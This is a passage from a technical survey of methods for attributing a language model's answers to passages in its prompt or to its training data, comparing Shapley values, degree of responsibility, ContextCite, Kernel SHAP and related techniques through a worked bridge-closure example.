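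Bienvenu and colleagues argue that two of the four axioms, additivity and efficiency, don't carry over to yes-or-no outcomes. They study which facts in a database are responsible for the answer to a query. If "yes" counts as 1, two yes answers sum to 2, which is not a possible answer, so additivity makes no sense. Efficiency forces the scores to sum to 1 however many facts support the answer, so adding one relevant fact changes the other facts' scores. They propose scoring facts by the smallest sets of facts that are enough for a "yes". But they prove that each of their measures is the Shapley value of some other game, which suggests that the choice of value function is at least as important as the choice of axioms. Additivity is easier to defend for a judge model's probabilities, or for grades summed over many questions.

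*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that for some functions, Shapley values give non-zero scores to inputs that are irrelevant to the prediction and zero to relevant ones. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) concludes that the approach is "fundamentally flawed", and suggests that one cause is counting sets of inputs that should not count. The conflict is partly about what to measure. If the judge model's verdict is "close" whenever the probability is at least 0.5, the log never changes the verdict, yet it scores 0.067. If we instead set v(S) to 1 for "close" and 0 otherwise, the Shapley values become 1/2, 1/2 and, for the log, 0. This fixes the problem in this example but doesn't refute the general result, which is only that Shapley values go wrong for some functions.

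A more practical complaint is that people can't tell from a Shapley value what to do. Adding B, a second document about the cracks, to A doesn't raise the probability any further, though A's positive score might suggest that it would. Kumar and colleagues also cite research by Kaur and colleagues on data scientists who used a popular Shapley tool. Many misunderstood the scores but still relied on them to decide whether a model was ready to deploy.

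### Degree of responsibility

Philosophers who study actual causation, meaning which events caused a particular outcome, handle redundancy without averaging. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, start with an election won 11–0. No single vote made a difference, so on a simple counterfactual test no voter caused the victory. But if five voters had switched sides, each of the remaining six votes would have been decisive.

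Chockler and Halpern define an item's degree of responsibility as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things we have to change to make the outcome depend on the item. These changes must not alter the outcome while the item stays in place. If no set of changes meets both conditions, the degree is 0. In an election won 11–0, each voter for the winner has a degree of 1/6 (k = 5), and in one won 6–5, each has a degree of 1 (k = 0).

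This rule needs a yes-or-no outcome, so we use the 0.5 threshold again. The verdict depends on A only when B is removed. It is then "close" with A and C (0.90) but not with C alone (0.20). Because this takes one removal, A's degree is 1/2, and so is B's. The log's degree is 0 because the verdict doesn't depend on it, whichever other sources are removed.

These happen to be the Shapley values of the yes-or-no verdict, but degrees of responsibility don't divide a fixed total. In a 6–5 vote, they sum to 6. They can also be very sensitive to the threshold. If the city closes bridges only at 0.85 or above, the log becomes decisive, because the probability without it is 0.80. Its degree rises from 0 to 1, while A and B stay at 1/2.

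Chockler and Halpern also discuss a case in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's hits it before Billy's arrives. A model that records only who threw gives each of them a degree of responsibility of 1/2. Adding variables for whose rock hit the bottle shows that Billy's throw was not a cause. Our eight values are like the simpler model because they can't show which copy the judge model used. The richer model gives Suzy full responsibility, but only by considering a scenario in which she doesn't throw and Billy, whose aim is perfect, misses anyway. Chockler and Halpern would let us exclude unreasonable scenarios like that, which would return Suzy's degree of responsibility to 1/2. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a later refinement that takes into account what is normal or typical.

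*From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) points out that the measure ignores how many different sets of changes would make an item decisive, which has led researchers to develop Shapley-based versions. Bienvenu and colleagues describe a related oddity. If one report is enough for the verdict by itself, and two notes are enough only together, all three have a degree of 1/2, although the report seems to matter more. The Shapley values are 2/3 for the report and 1/6 for each note.

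All of this assumes that we know the facts. Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of *blame*, which accounts for what someone could have foreseen. It is the expected degree of responsibility given what that person believed beforehand. If ten marksmen fire and only one has a live bullet, but none of them knows who, that marksman has responsibility 1 and each of the ten has blame 1/10. Suppose the newspaper thought there was an even chance that the official already had the inspection report. Its degree of responsibility would be 1/2 if the official had the report and 1 otherwise, so its blame for the closure would be 3/4.

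### Choosing by purpose

Two rules for dividing credit can disagree without either being wrong. *Multi-Resolution Attribution from Adaptive Routing State* (2026) makes this point in comparing Shapley values with a measure of which models a system prefers to send work to. A sensible way to choose a rule is to start from the decision the scores will inform.

Leave-one-out tests whether a single source can be removed. If several sources look dispensable, the analyst should run the model again leaving all of them out before deleting any. The Shapley value is suited to dividing a fixed sum, but the analyst must first decide whether copies count as separate items and whether the original should come first. Banzhaf is better for ranking sources when the values are noisy. The degree of responsibility measures how close a source came to deciding a yes-or-no verdict, and an auditor who uses it should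 report it at more than one threshold. A developer tracing a bad answer will usually want the interaction scores as well.

With only three sources, it is best to publish all eight values alongside any scores. They fit on one line, and a reader who prefers another rule can apply it without running the model again.

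## How many model runs the scores require

The bridge case needed only eight runs, but each extra source doubles the number of subsets to run. Ten sources have 1,024 subsets and 20 have 1,048,576. If each run took a second, running all the subsets of 20 sources one after another would take about 12 days. Leave-one-out scores for the same 20 sources would need 21 runs, one with every source and 20 that each leave out a different source.

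For a longer prompt, researchers can look for a way to compute exact Shapley values with fewer runs, or estimate the values from a sample of runs. Assumptions about how the model combines its sources can reduce the number of runs further.

### Exact values

For some models, an algorithm can work out the Shapley values from the model's internal structure without trying every subset. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) shows that this depends on the type of model and on what replaces a missing input. Baseline Shapley values use one fixed replacement. Interventional values use replacements drawn at random, regardless of the remaining inputs, while conditional values use replacements drawn from cases that match those inputs.

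| Model | Baseline | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, decision trees, tree ensembles that predict a number, weighted automata (simple sequence models) | tractable | tractable | tractable if the inputs are independent, otherwise hard |
| Tree ensembles that vote on a category | hard | hard | hard |
| Sigmoid networks and recurrent ReLU networks (two kinds of neural network) | hard | hard | hard |

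"Tractable" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. "Hard" means that no algorithm runs that fast on every model of that type unless P = NP or a similar statement is true, which most computer scientists doubt.

The proof for neural networks uses weighted voting. Suppose each party in a parliament has a number of seats and a motion needs a fixed number of votes to pass. Deciding whether a small party can ever tip the result is a hard problem. Marzouk and colleagues build a network that reproduces the vote, so a fast way to compute the network's Shapley values would also quickly show whether the party can tip the result.

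The baseline version most closely matches replacing a document with a fixed placeholder, and computing it is hard even for networks much simpler than a language model. These are worst-case results and don't show that any particular prompt is hard. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk, Bassan and Katz, 2025) identifies an exception for binarized networks, whose weights take only two values (SHAP is the usual name for Shapley values of a model's inputs). The computation is tractable for these networks if the width of the layers is fixed, but remains hard if only the number of layers is fixed. This helps little with language models, because their layers are thousands of units wide.

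### Sampling random orders

Since the Shapley value is an average over all orders, we can estimate it from a random sample of orders. We shuffle the sources, run the model with none of them, then add them one at a time and rerun the model after each. In the bridge case, the order B, C, A gives probabilities of 0.20, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.90, so B gets 0.60, C gets 0.10 and A gets 0. We repeat this with new shuffles and average each source's contributions.

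*Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* (2021) notes that each run is used twice, as the "after" for one source and the "before" for the next, which halves the number of runs needed. It traces permutation sampling to 1960, when Mann and Shapley used it to study voting in the electoral college.

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent bounded quantities, tells us how many orders are enough. If the values are probabilities, every marginal contribution lies between −1 and 1. The chance that the average of m contributions misses the true Shapley value by ε or more is then at most 2·exp(−mε²/2). With n sources, the chance of missing at least one of them is at most n times that. To keep this below δ, we need

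m ≥ (2/ε²) × ln(2n/δ)

For 20 sources and 95% confidence that every score is within 0.05 of its exact value, this gives 800 × ln(800), or about 5,350 orders. Each order takes 20 runs, because we can reuse the run with no sources, so the total is about 107,000 runs. *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (2019) uses the same argument for training examples, where each run means training a model.

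The number of orders rises slowly with the number of sources, but each order gets longer. For 1,000 sources, the formula gives about 8,500 orders and 8.5 million runs.

### Why practice needs fewer runs

Hoeffding's bound covers the worst case, in which a source can move the probability from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. Most sources move it much less, and the number of orders required is proportional to the square of the range. If every contribution fell within a band 0.2 wide instead of 2, 54 orders would be enough. *Rewarding the Heroes* (2026), which divides credit among clients that train a shared model, measured a range so narrow that its 50 orders were 3.5 times what the bound required. It also sorted 1,000 clients into 31 groups and scored the groups, which makes each order much shorter. A measured range may be too narrow, however, because it covers only the combinations that were tried.

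A source needs fewer orders if its contributions are usually similar than if they vary a lot, even if the range is the same. *Accelerated Shapley Value Approximation for Data Evaluation* (2023) therefore uses Bernstein's inequality, which takes the variance into account. In the bridge case, A's contributions have a standard deviation of 0.32. If the contributions of all 20 sources in a longer prompt varied that much, about 370 orders, or 7,400 runs, would probably be enough. This estimate uses a normal approximation, which is less strict than Hoeffding's bound.

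It also helps to use each random order twice, forwards and backwards, as *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling* (2026) does. In the bridge case, a single order gives A 0, 0.60 or 0.70, mostly depending on whether B came first. Averaging any order with its reverse gives A between 0.30 and 0.35, close to the true 0.317, because B comes first in exactly one of the two. The climate study also had exact values to compare its estimates with, because it had only 14 factors and a climate model that took little enough compute to run on all 16,384 subsets.

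*Adalina* (Li, Yu and Low, 2026) samples subsets instead of orders. Each run then updates every source's score, up or down depending on whether the source was in the prompt. The paper's bound limits the combined error across sources, not the largest error for any single source. To keep the root-mean-square error across the 20 sources below 0.05, the formula gives about 9,100 runs, even in the worst case.

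Other ways of reducing the number of runs bias the scores. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026) describes a method from Ghorbani and Zou that stops going through an order once the value is close to the final one, and counts the remaining items' contributions as zero. In the bridge case, a tolerance of 0.10 would stop every order before the log (C) could add anything, so C's score would fall from 0.067 to 0.

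Naudot and colleagues instead compute Shapley values inside a small window that slides along the prompt, and leave everything outside it in place. With twenty sources and a window of four, this takes at most 272 runs. But if the inspection report and the news article were ten documents apart, they would never share a window, and each would score zero, as with leave-one-out.

All these figures assume we can see the model's probabilities. If we see only verdicts, the 5,350 orders are still enough, provided every run is fresh, because the difference between two yes-or-no verdicts also lies between −1 and 1. But the randomness of the verdicts increases the variance, so we can save fewer runs.

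### Assuming that few combinations matter

SPEX, the interaction method from Kang and colleagues, assumes that only a few combinations of items matter and that each contains only a few items. Any value function on n items can be written as a sum of 2ⁿ terms, one for each combination. Each term adds or subtracts a fixed amount, depending on whether the prompt contains an even or an odd number of the items in that combination. If almost all the amounts are near zero, we only have to find the few that are not.

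SPEX finds them by choosing which items to mask. It first runs the model on 256 masked versions of the prompt, designed so that the terms fall into 256 groups and each group's total can be calculated from the outputs. If there are few large terms, most groups contain at most one of them. SPEX then changes which items are masked, following a fixed set of patterns, and reruns the model. A term changes sign whenever a pattern affects an odd number of its items, so the sequence of sign changes identifies which items the term combines. The patterns come from an error-correcting code, which is the kind used to reconstruct a message from a noisy signal. SPEX does this with three different groupings. When it identifies a term in one grouping, it subtracts that term from the others, which can expose further terms.

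One question had 128 sentences, which allow 341,376 combinations of three. The top three-way combination was exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary.

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) estimates that SPEX needs about 20,000 runs for 100 items. The number of runs grows with the logarithm of the number of items, so 1,000 items need only about 50% more. That is still too many runs for large models, so ProxySPEX also assumes that if a large combination matters, smaller combinations within it usually matter too. It masks items at random, trains decision trees to predict the model's output, and extracts the important combinations from the trees. This takes about a tenth as many runs as SPEX for the same accuracy.

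Butler and colleagues tested the extra assumption on examples from two tasks. When they removed one item from a combination with a large term, the term for the remaining items was also among the largest more than 80% of the time. But they found these terms by running SPEX until its predictions were good, so the test provides little evidence about prompts on which SPEX fails. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that SPEX can fail when many combinations matter. A model that sided with the majority of 51 documents would be a bad case, because every set of three documents would interact equally.

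### Leave-one-out scores for very long prompts

Leave-one-out needs only one run per item, but this adds up if we want to score each of 100,000 tokens. In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, published in November 2026, Liaw and colleagues prove that for a "stable" model, the number of calls needed to estimate all the scores depends on the permitted error and not on the length of the prompt. For an error proportional to ε and a 99% chance of success, it grows in proportion to √log(1/ε)/ε. (If the prompt has fewer items than that, the algorithm simply removes them one at a time.)

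The method assigns each item a number from 0 (present) to 1 (absent) that controls how much the rest of the model can attend to it. Backpropagation, the standard technique for training neural networks, computes how fast the output starts to change as each number increases from 0. It does this for all the items at once, using a few times as much computation as an ordinary run. The rate usually changes as the number increases, so the algorithm also needs higher-order corrections.

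To get these, the algorithm moves all the dials together by random amounts and calculates how the rates change. The result for each item mixes its own effect with the other items' effects. The algorithm multiplies this result by a factor built from the item's own random amount and averages over many draws. This cancels the other items' effects, because their random amounts are unrelated to that item's. The algorithm then removes the items with the noisiest estimates one by one and measures their effects directly.

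The stability condition comes from Gunn (2026), in *How to sketch a learning algorithm*. We write the output as a power series in the dials, T⁽ʳ⁾ being the collection of all the r-th-order coefficients. The condition is that for every B > 0 and every r ≥ 1,

‖T⁽ʳ⁾‖ ≤ α(B)/Bʳ

where ‖T⁽ʳ⁾‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared coefficients. Higher-order effects therefore have to shrink faster than any fixed exponential rate. For the number of calls not to depend on length, α(B) must also stay bounded as the prompt grows. This limits the total noise across all the items, so a longer prompt can't contain more and more items with noisy estimates.

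Liaw and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound. A method that can only request outputs and derivatives at settings of its choice can do better by at most a constant factor. Their proof uses functions whose leave-one-out values are the diagonal entries of a random matrix. Each request reveals only a couple of products of that matrix with a vector, and too few products leave at least half of the diagonal entries uncertain. A method that examined the model's internal computation might still do better.

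This method has no advantage for short prompts. With ε and the failure probability both at 0.05, the constants in the proof imply about 18,000 calls, most of which take several times as much compute as an ordinary run. Those constants are probably pessimistic, but scoring a prompt with 20 documents without the method takes only 21 ordinary runs.

The experiment was small, as the paper says. Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, answered a question about a heat-sensitive coating from 12 short passages, only one of which was relevant. The researchers directly measured the effect of removing that passage and used the new method for the other 11, with eight random draws per trial. The estimated coefficients shrank over the four orders they checked, as stability requires. The new estimates also varied less than those from a version of Gunn's earlier method. But this was an easy case because the 11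 passages were irrelevant, and one prompt isn't enough to tell whether α stays bounded as prompts get longer.

### Predicting the effect of deleting training data

Gunn developed the idea to predict what a model would have done without some of its training examples, a problem that takes more computation. Suppose a model produces a picture that resembles an artist's work. The direct test is to retrain the model without that artist's work and see how likely it is to produce the same picture, but this takes a full training run for each artist.

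Gunn's scheme does most of its computation before anyone needs to know which picture or artist will be studied. It repeats the training many times, each time giving every example a small random change in weight. It stores each of the model's parameters as a short polynomial that describes how the parameter would change if the weight changes were larger. To predict the effect of deleting examples, the scheme evaluates the picture's probability on all the stored polynomials and combines the results using the random numbers assigned to the deleted examples.

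Most earlier methods, including influence functions, assume that the effect of deleting a group of examples is the sum of the effects of deleting each one. This assumption can be badly wrong when the examples are near-copies. Gunn's scheme doesn't rely on it, and its predictions become more accurate with more computation, provided that the training process and the measured output together are stable.

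The compute for training and prediction and the storage required all grow by a factor of roughly log(1/δ)/ε², where δ is the chance of failure. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the constants in the proof give about 61,000 modified training runs and at least as many stored models. No developer could do this for a large language model.

In practice, far fewer runs may be enough. Gunn used 500 runs of microgpt, a tiny language model trained for 1,000 steps on a list of names. He first made small changes to the model and its optimizer. He deleted the 18 names that contain an "x" and predicted how well the model would then handle "max". Including second- and third-order effects gave better predictions than a linear approximation. The coefficients also shrank fast enough to satisfy the stability condition.

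Gunn did not test how stability changes with model size or the amount of training data. The guaranteed error also depends on the number of deleted examples, d, and equals ε × α(4√d). The α term is α(17) for the 18 names and α(126) for an artist with 1,000 pictures in the training data. Nobody has measured how large α(126) would be for a model people use.

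## Scoring the passages in a prompt

Scoring the passages in a prompt takes far fewer runs than scoring training data, often only a few dozen. The best-known method, ContextCite (Cohen-Wang et al.), deletes sentences at random and fits a simple model to the results.

### Fitting a linear model to random deletions

ContextCite works as follows:

1. Run the language model on the full prompt and keep its response.
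2. Split the context into sentences.
3. Toss a fair coin for each sentence and delete those that come up tails. Repeat this to get, say, 32 shortened prompts.
4. For each shortened prompt, compute the probability p that the model would give the original response, and convert it to a logit, log(p/(1 − p)).
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the logit from which sentences are present. Each sentence's weight is its score.

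The logit is used because a probability must stay between 0 and 1, while a sum of weights can be any number. On the logit scale, a rise in probability from 0.50 to 0.90 is the same size as a rise from 0.90 to about 0.99.

In Cohen-Wang and colleagues' main example, a model answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences, and ContextCite used 32 ablations. Ordinary regression can't determine 98 weights from 32 results, because countless sets of weights would fit perfectly. ContextCite therefore uses LASSO, a form of regression that penalizes the total size of the weights, so a sentence gets a nonzero weight only if that improves the fit enough. This works when few sentences matter. The number of ablations needed grows in proportion to the number of sentences that matter, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences. In the Antarctica example,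 two sentences had most of the influence on the answer, and removing both had about the same effect as adding together the effects of removing each one alone.

The same 32 runs can also score any single statement in the response, because only the fit has to be repeated. Scoring words instead of sentences works less well. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest this may be because an answer depends on too many words at once, or because words depend on each other too strongly for a linear model.

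### Testing the scores

Cohen-Wang and colleagues used two tests. The *top-k log-probability drop* is how far the log-probability of the original response falls after the k highest-scoring sentences are deleted. The *linear datamodeling score* also tests the scores of lower-ranked sentences. To compute it, the researchers make a new set of random deletions, add up the scores of the sentences left in each prompt, and compare the ranking of these totals with the ranking of the original response's actual probabilities. A score of 1 means the rankings agree perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

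The ContextCite paper ran both tests on two small open models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, using up to 1,000 examples from each of two question-answering datasets and one dataset of news articles to summarize. With 32 ablations, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, attention, gradients and text similarity, and using up to 256 could improve it further. It could never beat leave-one-out when only one passage was deleted (k = 1), because leave-one-out by definition finds the most damaging single deletion. Both tests suit ContextCite because they measure the effects of deletions, and the method is fitted to deletions.

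### How redundancy breaks the fit

Cohen-Wang and colleagues expected a linear model to fail when several sources contain the same information, but they did not measure this. The bridge case shows how it happens. If we fit a linear model to the logits of all eight values, without the LASSO penalty, the report (A) and the article (B) each get a weight of 1.59 and the log (C) gets 0.61. Converted back to probabilities, the fit looks like this:

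| Sources in the prompt | none | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual probability of "close" | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Linear fit | 0.29 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.95 |

According to the fit, deleting the report alone lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.79, but this deletion actually has no effect. Deleting both copies, the report and the article, lowers the fitted probability by 0.52, but the actual drop is 0.70.

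The tests may not reveal the problem. Over these eight prompts, the linear fit has a linear datamodeling score of 0.80, which looks respectable, compared with 0.52 for leave-one-out. On the other test, the better method depends on k. At k = 1, deleting the linear fit's top passage (the report or the article) doesn't change the log-probability, while deleting leave-one-out's top passage (the log) lowers it by 0.12. At k = 2, deleting the linear fit's top two passages (the two documents about the cracks) lowers it by 1.50, while the drop for leave-one-out is still 0.12.

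More copies make the problem worse. If five sentences state the same fact, a random ablation deletes all five only once in 32 tries on average. A set of 32 ablations has a 36% chance of never deleting all five, and the fact then appears not to matter. Cohen-Wang and colleagues recommend keeping a few ablations out of the fit and checking whether the scores predict them. This check is worth doing, but if the held-out ablations are also random, they will usually not delete all five either, so an analyst still has to delete suspected copies together.

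### Making leave-one-out cheaper

Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, kept leave-one-out as the target and looked for ways to compute it faster.

One way to speed up scoring is caching. Most language models process each token using only the tokens before it, so deleting the 50th sentence doesn't change the calculations for the first 49, and software can store and reuse them. In theory this halves the work, though in practice it made scoring about 1.6 times as fast, with almost no change in the scores.

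Another method is to score whole paragraphs first, keep the best few, and score sentences only within those. On a set of questions that require combining several documents, a paragraph's score had a correlation of 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' scores. But if two paragraphs each contain the key fact, both may score near zero, and the method would discard them before scoring any of their sentences.

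Using a smaller model reduces computation the most. The large model writes the answer, and a small model from the same family then computes how likely that answer is with and without each sentence. For answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a correlation of 0.94 with the large model's own, and scores from a 1-billion-parameter one had a correlation of 0.88. As a compromise, the small model can pick a shortlist of sentences for the large model to rescore. The 8-billion-parameter model's top ten included 85% of the sentences that stood out in the large model's scores.

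Combining these methods made scoring more than 300 times as fast, so it took about a thirtieth as long as writing the answer. At a 300-fold speed-up, agreement with human annotators on which sentences mattered fell by only 10%, though agreement with the large model's exact scores fell further. Even a perfect approximation of leave-one-out would share its weakness with copies.

### Shapley scores for retrieved documents

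If a RAG system retrieves ten documents, Kernel SHAP can estimate their Shapley values without running the model on all 1,024 subsets. Like ContextCite, it fits a linear model to the results of deletions, but it gives each subset of s documents out of n the weight

(n − 1) / [ C(n, s) × s × (n − s) ]

where C(n, s) is the number of subsets of that size. The fit must also match the values for the empty and full prompts exactly. With these weights, a fit to every subset gives the Shapley values themselves. (With equal weights and plain probabilities, it would give the Banzhaf values.) For ten documents, a prompt with one document counts 70 times as much as a prompt with five.

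*Source Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Nematov, Kalai and colleagues, 2025) compared several approximations with exact Shapley values. The test used 100 questions from each of two datasets, with ten documents per question, five of them relevant. The value function was the log-probability of the model's original answer. Kernel SHAP came closest to the exact values, followed closely by ContextCite.

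They also tried every way of deleting k documents to find the most damaging set, and checked how much of that set was in each method's top k. These are the results for a Llama model on one of the datasets. The last row is what picking documents at random would give.

| Method | Runs | Share found, k = 2 | Share found, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley | 1,024 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Kernel SHAP | 100 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
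| ContextCite | 100 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Kernel SHAP | 32 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| ContextCite | 32 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Sampling random orders, stopping early | 100 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Leave-one-out | 11 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Random choice | 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

Leave-one-out is barely better than chance at finding the five documents that matter most together. Even exact Shapley values miss about a fifth of that set, because a single score per document doesn't show which documents can replace each other. Using all 1,024 runs instead of 100 also improves the results very little.

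Cohen-Wang and colleagues also compared the two linear methods, but found that removing ContextCite's top-ranked sentences caused larger drops than removing Kernel SHAP's, especially when there were few ablations. The results are compatible because a method can approximate the Shapley values more closely without being better at finding the sentences whose removal causes the largest drops.

*Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* describes a steadier version of Kernel SHAP. The method runs the language model about ten times per document, using pairs of prompts in which one contains exactly the documents that the other leaves out. It then fits Kernel SHAP 200 times to different samples of those runs and averages the results. The averages were closer to the exact Shapley values than a single fit was, with no extra runs of the language model.

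### Redundancy, complementarity and synergy

Nematov and colleagues also wrote questions about invented places and people, so the model couldn't answer from memory. Each prompt had two useful documents followed by eight useless ones, and they ran each prompt again with the two useful documents swapped.

When the two documents were near-duplicates, the first one got the higher score. Nematov and colleagues call this position bias, but their example suggests the scores may be right. One document describes a greeting as "touching elbows" and the other calls it an "elbow-touch greeting", and the model's answer used the wording of whichever came first. The value function was the probability of that exact answer, so the document that supplied the wording should score higher. A value function that ignored wording might have split the credit evenly.

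For complementary documents, which each supply half of the answer, all the methods picked out the right two. (The printed example is a weak test, though, because the model's answer says that a magical loom performs two functions and doesn't name either.)

The methods had more trouble with synergy. One question asked for the salary of a planet's most popular actor. A linking document named the actor, and a salary document gave that actor's salary. Every method scored the salary document much higher, whichever document came first, and the pattern held on average across the questions of this type and all three models tested. Nematov and colleagues conclude that the methods undervalue the linking document. But if each document had been worthless without the other, their exact Shapley values would have been equal. The salary document contains both the name and the figure, so a model could probably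 guess most of the answer from it alone. The linking document establishes that this is the right actor, which matters a great deal for justifying the answer but may have much less effect on the probability of its words.

### Scoring one word or number

Sentence scores for a whole answer are too coarse for a user who wants to check a single date in it. *TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) scores single tokens by replacing the language model with a much simpler predictor.

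The method stores each token in the context with an embedding (a list of numbers that represents meaning) of the text before it. To score the sources of a token in the answer, it embeds the answer up to that point and finds the most similar stored entries. In the tested version, the predictor copies the token from the closest entry. The value of a set of entries is 1 if copying from its closest entry gives the right token and 0 otherwise. For a predictor this simple, an algorithm can compute exact Shapley values quickly.

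Suppose the judge model in the bridge case writes that inspectors found the cracks in 2019. The three closest entries, in order, might be "inspectors found cracks in" (followed by 2019), "workers repainted the bridge in" (2016) and "the report appeared in" (2019). Their Shapley values are 5/6, −1/6 and 1/3. The 2016 entry scores below zero because, if the first entry were missing, it would be used instead of the third and give the wrong year.

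On a dataset where people had marked which passage each short answer came from, TokenShapley picked the right passage for 91–93% of the answers, depending on the model. Most of its tests were of this kind, so they mainly measure whether it finds supporting text. The method never runs the language model without the passages, and the model may not have relied on the same entries as the simple predictor. Xiao and colleagues did test dependence by deleting top-scoring sentences from news articles. The log-probability of Llama's summary fell by 1.01 when TokenShapley scored the sentences and by 1.38 when ContextCite scored them using 64 ablations. TokenShapley also relies on exact matches, so it would struggle to connect "twelve" in an answer with "12" in a source.

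### Attention, gradients and similarity

Some signals need no ablations. Attention weights are numbers inside the model that control how much each token draws on earlier ones, and adding up the weights from the answer to a passage gives that passage a score. Gradients measure how fast the answer's probability would change if the numbers representing a passage's words changed slightly. Text similarity compares the embeddings of the passage and the answer without using the language model.

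None of these methods is a dependable substitute for deletion. In Cohen-Wang and colleagues' tests, attention performed nearly as well as ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini. Someone using a different model would have to run ablations to find out how well attention works on it. Attention shows where information could flow, but later layers may not use that information. Gradients describe the effect of tiny changes, so they may not predict the effect of deleting a whole passage.

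A more basic problem with similarity is that a passage can resemble the answer without having affected it. In Xiao and colleagues' news test, deleting the sentences most similar to the summary lowered its log-probability by only 0.46. A search engine's ranking is no better as a guide to what the model used. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* reports that the top search result fell outside the three documents with the highest Shapley-style scores in 16% to 77.5% of queries, depending on the dataset and models.

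In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested signals from the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes for each token at each layer. They chose questions the model could answer from memory and asked each question twice, once with a passage that agreed with its answer and once with an edited passage that named a different answer. They then tried to predict from the difference in hidden states between the two prompts whether the model would follow the edited passage or its memory.

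On 112 clear choices by a Llama model, accuracy depended heavily on how the difference in hidden states was summarized. Accuracy here is the chance of ranking a random pair of opposite choices correctly, so guessing would score 0.5. Movement along the main direction in which the differences varied scored 0.593, hardly better than guessing. The total size of the difference scored 0.960, and ContextCite scored 0.868. On a larger dataset, the gap between the two hidden-state measures was smaller, with movement along the main direction scoring 0.859 and total size scoring 0.978.

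When Yu and colleagues pushed the hidden states along the main direction, 24 of 110 answers switched from memory to the passage. An equally large push based only on size, the better predictor, switched none. A signal can therefore predict reliance well without causing it. Yu and colleagues also point out that their experiments can't identify the source of an answer when memory and passage agree, which is the situation most users are in. The size measure needs a second run with an edited passage, so it takes more compute than reading off attention weights.

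### When only the answers are visible

*Quantifying Document Impact in RAG-LLMs* (Gerami, Faghih and Duraiswami, 2026) presents the Influence Score, which can be calculated from sampled answers alone. The score is how much the answers vary in meaning when the prompt contains all the documents, minus how much they vary when it contains only the document being scored.

To test it, they planted one false document among five and collected cases where the model then answered wrongly. The false document had the highest Influence Score in 86% of cases. Simply asking the model to identify it worked in 73–87% of cases, depending on the model and dataset, so the advantage was small. (At least one figure in their results must be wrong, since it has the false document in the top two less often than in first place.)

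The formula ranks documents only by how consistent the model's answers are when it sees each document alone, because the variation in answers when it sees all the documents is the same for every document. A document that reliably led to a different answer would therefore rank high even if it had no effect on the answer the user received.

### The methods compared

In this table, n is the number of passages.

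| Method | Access needed | Runs needed | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Probabilities | n + 1 | Gives copies scores near zero |
| ContextCite | Probabilities | 32 to 256 in tests | Misjudges copies and other effects that don't add up |
| AttriBoT | Probabilities from a small related model; control of the software for caching | Up to about n + 1, mostly on smaller models or shorter prompts | Same as leave-one-out; grouping can discard copies in separate paragraphs |
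| Kernel SHAP | Probabilities | About 10 per document | Doesn't show which documents can replace each other |
| TokenShapley | Embeddings of the context and answer | No ablations | Scores a simpler predictor; needs exact word matches |
| Attention | Model internals | 1 | Works on some models and not others |
| Gradients | Model internals | 1, plus a backward pass | Measures tiny changes, not removal |
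| Text similarity | Text only | None | Can't tell whether the model used a passage |
| Size of hidden-state change | Model internals and an edited passage | 2 | Can't identify the source when passage and memory agree |
| Influence Score | Sampled answers | Several for each document, and several with all of them | Can favour a document that leads to a different answer |

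## Scoring the arguments in a debate or a case

We can remove the documents in the bridge case in any combination and still have a sensible prompt. Arguments are harder to separate. Suppose the official holds a short debate before asking the judge model whether to close the bridge:

- a: The supports have cracks, so the bridge could fail.
- b: Closing the bridge would cut the hospital off from half the city.
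- c: That's wrong, because ambulances can use the tunnel.

Argument c matters to the verdict only because it answers b. If we delete b but keep c, the judge reads a reply to a missing objection and could probably still infer the objection from c.

One way to score the arguments in a debate is to draw the debate as a graph and calculate how each argument affects the conclusion. Another is to edit the transcript and rerun the judge.

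### Turning a debate into a graph

A quantitative bipolar argumentation framework is a graph of arguments with two kinds of link, attack and support. Each argument has an initial strength from 0 to 1, which represents how credible or important it is before we consider the others. A rule then sets each argument's final strength from its initial strength and the final strengths of the arguments that attack or support it. The topic is the argument whose final strength we want to explain, in this case "close the bridge".

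Kampik, Potyka and colleagues (2024), in *Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Graphs*, compare five such rules. One of them, DF-QuAD, first combines an argument's attackers and supporters into a single number:

f = Π over attackers (1 − strength) − Π over supporters (1 − strength)

A product with no terms counts as 1. If the argument's initial strength is w, its final strength is w + (1 − w) × f when f is positive and w + w × f when f is negative.

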